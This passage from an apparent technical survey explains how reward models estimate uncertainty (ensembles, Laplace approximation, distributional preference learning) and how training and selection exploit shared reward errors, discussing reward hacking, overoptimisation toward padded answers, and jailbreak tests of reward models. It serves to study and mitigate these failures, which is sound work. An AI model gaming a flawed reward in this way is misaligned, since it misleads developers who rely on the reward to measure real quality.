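Gans recommends a larger τ when developers have to build the reward into the language model. When objectives may change, Gans prefers to leave the model unchanged and choose among its answers afterwards. This makes it easier to change the objective later, but it doesn't remove the error in the reward. If a developer draws four answers from the original model and picks the one with the highest learned reward, average acceptability is 0.84. With 100 answers, it falls to 0.47 because the third answer is likely to be among them.

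Some training algorithms worsen the effects of reward errors. Group Relative Policy Optimization generates several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Pan and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for a brief tip. A good short answer gets a reward of 8, and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords gets 20. The average for the group of four answers is 9, so after normalization the short answer scores −0.15 and the long one +1.66, and training discourages the better answer. The highest score possible in a group of four is 1.73, so the long answer has almost as much influence as the algorithm allows.

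### Approximating the posterior of a large network

Markov chain Monte Carlo over all the parameters of a large reward model would take far too much computation, so researchers use cheaper substitutes. *RewardUQ* compares four:

- An ensemble of small networks, or heads, that all read the same frozen features from a language model. The average of their rewards is the estimate and the standard deviation is the uncertainty.
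- An ensemble of adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that adjust every layer of the language model.
- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network several times and measures how much the reward changes.
- A Laplace approximation for a single linear head on frozen features.

In the first two, training also pulls each member's rewards towards an average of zero. Comparisons do not determine the zero point, so without this step two members could agree on every comparison and still appear to disagree because their rewards differed by a constant.

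The Laplace approximation treats the reward as θ · z, where z is the list of features that the language model computes for an answer. The standard deviation of an answer's reward is then

√(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = Σ p(1 − p) ΔzΔzᵀ + cI

The sum runs over the comparisons, Δz is the difference between the two answers' features, p is the predicted probability of the choice, and c comes from the prior. Suppose people make 1,000 comparisons between answers that differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second, and are nearly indifferent each time. With c = 1, the weight on the first feature then has a standard deviation of 0.06, while the weight on the second keeps its prior standard deviation of 1. An answer that is unusual in the second feature therefore gets an uncertain reward, much as lava did in Lavaland.

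*RewardUQ* follows earlier work in omitting the factor p(1 − p) to save computation. The factor is at most 1/4, so for features with plenty of data, the resulting standard deviation is at most half the one from the full formula.

*RewardUQ* compared the methods using training sets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Laplace approximation scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three training sets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Frozen features worked much better when they came from a model already trained on about 26 million comparisons than from a general language model. *RewardUQ* measured accuracy and calibration on a standard test set and did not use the reward models to train anything, so a high score does not show that a method prevents overoptimisation.

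Other reward models predict a distribution directly. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) contrasts networks that output a variance for each reward with Bayesian networks that keep a posterior over their weights. A predicted variance can describe noise or disagreement in people's judgements, which more data does not remove.

Pan and colleagues train a network to predict many quantiles of the reward, then use held-out data to adjust the width of the interval so that it contains the observed reward at a chosen rate. During training, answers with wide intervals count for less. The guarantee on the interval assumes that new answers come from the same source as the held-out ones. Optimisation breaks this assumption by moving the language model towards answers rare in the original data.

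### Turning the spread into a choice

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests three ways of combining the rewards from an ensemble of reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) divides by the uncertainty instead of subtracting it.

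Suppose five reward models score a concise answer 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2. In one case they disagree about a padded answer and score it 4, 5, 9, 12 and 20. In another they all make the same mistake and score it 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21.

| Rule | Concise answer | Padded answer, models disagree | Padded answer, models share an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Lowest | 7.8 | 4.0 | 19.0 |
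| Average − 0.1 × variance | 8.0 | 5.9 | 19.95 |
| Average ÷ (1 + standard deviation) | 6.9 | 1.3 | 11.7 |

When the models disagree, every rule except the average picks the concise answer. When they share an error, every rule picks the padded one.

The score that Hahami and colleagues study can be used to choose the multiple, since it subtracts variance/(2τ) from the average when rewards are normally distributed. In their derivation, τ determines how strongly the score penalises an imaginary adversary for shifting the estimated distribution towards lower rewards. For simplicity, they use the same τ to limit changes to the language model, so a multiple of 0.1 sets both to 5, but a designer could choose the two separately. A different derivation, which treats the reward as the logarithm of a probability of success, adds variance/(2τ) to the average and so favours uncertain answers. The designer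 therefore has to decide whether to penalise uncertainty, because having a posterior does not settle this.

Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. With five members and normally distributed rewards, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance.

### What the experiments found

The first large tests replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model that counted as the truth. Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and selected among them with ensembles of much smaller reward models. Scoring answers by the ensemble's lowest reward or with a variance penalty did not lead to overoptimisation, but scoring them by the plain average did when 25% of the comparison labels were noisy. When they used reinforcement learning instead of selection, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate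 it.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles did better than single reward models but still rewarded some bad answers, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted overoptimisation better than ensembles of linear heads. Both results suggest that members need to differ in how they represent an answer as well as in how they weigh its features.

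Singha's discounting method, from April 2026, reports some of the largest reductions, though in grid worlds and simulated robots and not in language models. With the settings in the paper, the score of an action is

μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h)

where μ is the average of five estimates of the action's value, σ_m is their standard deviation, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the rewards that three simulated annotators assign. In the smallest grid, a trap pays an apparent reward of 4 and the goal pays 10.

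| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Standard learner | 16.2 |
| Measures both uncertainties but ignores them when acting | 13.5 |
| Discounts for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounts for disagreement between value estimates only | 4 |
| Discounts for both | 0 |

In the largest grid, trap visits fell from about 4,290 to 274, a 93.6% reduction, while three existing cautious methods did not reduce them. The comparison between versions is evidence that measuring uncertainty does little unless it affects the choice.

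However, the test favours the method. Singha programmed one of the annotators to be five times as noisy at traps as elsewhere, so disagreement marked exactly the places to avoid. It is also unclear whether the cautious agent reached the goal. Its average true return of −4.0 is what an agent would get by wandering until time ran out, since each step reduces the return by 0.1 and an episode lasts at most 40 steps. Its observed return of 9.1, though, suggests that it reached the goal. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the two returns, but these figures differ by 13.1.

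Division also ranks actions wrongly when values are negative. An action with an average value of −10 and a total uncertainty of 4 scores −2, so it ranks above an action with a certain value of −3. Singha's proof that uncertainty always lowers the score assumes a positive average, so the method depends on where the designer sets zero on the value scale.

For language models, Pan and colleagues report better calibration, less overoptimisation and better answers than standard training on three sets of human preferences.

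### Why agreement is weak evidence

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much an ensemble helps when its members make related errors. If each of J reward models has an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

An ensemble of J reward models whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ is as accurate as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. In a test with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that an ensemble of four was as accurate as about 1.5 independent models, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of members would be only as accurate as about 1.8 independent models.

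Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble reflects only the errors they do not share, so a developer who chose the ensemble with less disagreement could choose the less accurate one. For example, suppose two ensembles each have four models, and every model has an error variance of 1. In the first ensemble, 90% of the variance is common to all the models, so the expected variance between their scores is 0.075, and their average has an error variance of 0.925. In the second, the errors are independent, so the expected variance between scores is 0.75, but the average has an error variance of only 0.25.

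Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can detect an error that every model shares. If every model gives padded answers 3 points too many, the scores are the same as they would be if padded answers really were 3 points better. Planners who fitted class L to separate sets of ratings from 0 to 1 would likewise agree on dose 3.

Searching over more answers makes shared errors more harmful because of the optimizer's curse. Afrin and Shihab show that, for well-behaved errors with variance v, the reward of the best of K answers is overstated by at most √(2v log K) in expectation, excluding any error that affects every answer to the prompt equally. With K = 32, this bound is 1.3 for the ensemble with independent errors and 2.5 for the one with mostly shared errors.

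They also compared six ways of combining or selecting among five reward models. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems whose answers can be checked exactly. The average reward picked a correct answer for 10.0% of problems. The lowest reward, the variance penalty and a rule that weighted the models by their error correlations each managed 10.8%, and the best single model 7.5%. None of the differences from the average reward was statistically clear. A perfect judge would have picked a correct answer for about 37% of problems. Using all five models did improve on using one at random, by 2.8 percentage points. The language model solved only 3% of problems on a typical try, so this test is weak evidence about stronger models.

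Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, and another reward model is a doubtful source. When Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families as stand-ins for the truth, the models' scores correlated at 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Experiments that treat a gold reward model as the truth, like those of Coste and colleagues, therefore show how well an ensemble tracks that model, which may have its own errors.

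### Annotators with different aims

All the methods so far assume that one correct reward exists. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when it doesn't, because people's choices depend on something the reward model cannot observe, which they call hidden context. Hidden context may be who the annotator is, which instructions they received, or even the day of the week.

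They prove that if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, and the reward model can represent any ranking, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count. This is the average probability that people prefer an answer to each of the others, and it corresponds to a well-known voting rule. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%, so the reward model ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. If C were not in the data, the reward model would rank A first.

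The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the majority pretended to rank B last, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators could influence a language model this way.

A Borda count ignores how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If the information has a utility of −1 for the 80% with high incomes and 20 for the rest, its average utility is 3.2. But only 20% of users prefer to see it, so the reward model learns to score answers higher without it. The researchers prove that when context is hidden, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. The fitted ranking matches that one if the hidden context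 has the same random effect on every answer.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a distribution of utilities for each answer. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and gives answer a the following probability of beating answer b:

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of utility values. The spread of this distribution represents differences between contexts, so unlike the spread of an ensemble, it does not vanish with unlimited data.

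Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public data set in which half of the comparisons concern helpfulness and the other half harmlessness. The reward models were given no labels to distinguish the two. To measure hidden context, the researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in utility that the answers explain. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. For the other version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Since 0.53 is the result for the combined data in one version and for harmlessness alone in the other, r² is informative only when comparing results from the same version.

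They then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and recorded how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
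| Mean and variance, average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of values, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of values, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution made the reward models slightly worse until the researchers scored answers by a low quantile. For the mean-and-variance version, the 1% quantile is μ − 2.33σ, so this score too subtracts a multiple of the spread. The subtraction helps because a harmful answer to a jailbreak scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, which gives it a wide distribution. The experiment tested only the reward models, so it does not show how a chatbot trained on these scores would behave.

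The same caution would not help the low-income students. The reward for including information about Pell Grants also varies widely, and its 1% quantile is −1, which is lower than the reward of 0 for leaving the information out. Choosing answers by a low quantile protects people from answers that are very bad in some contexts, but it also rules out answers that are very good for a minority and slightly annoying to everyone else.
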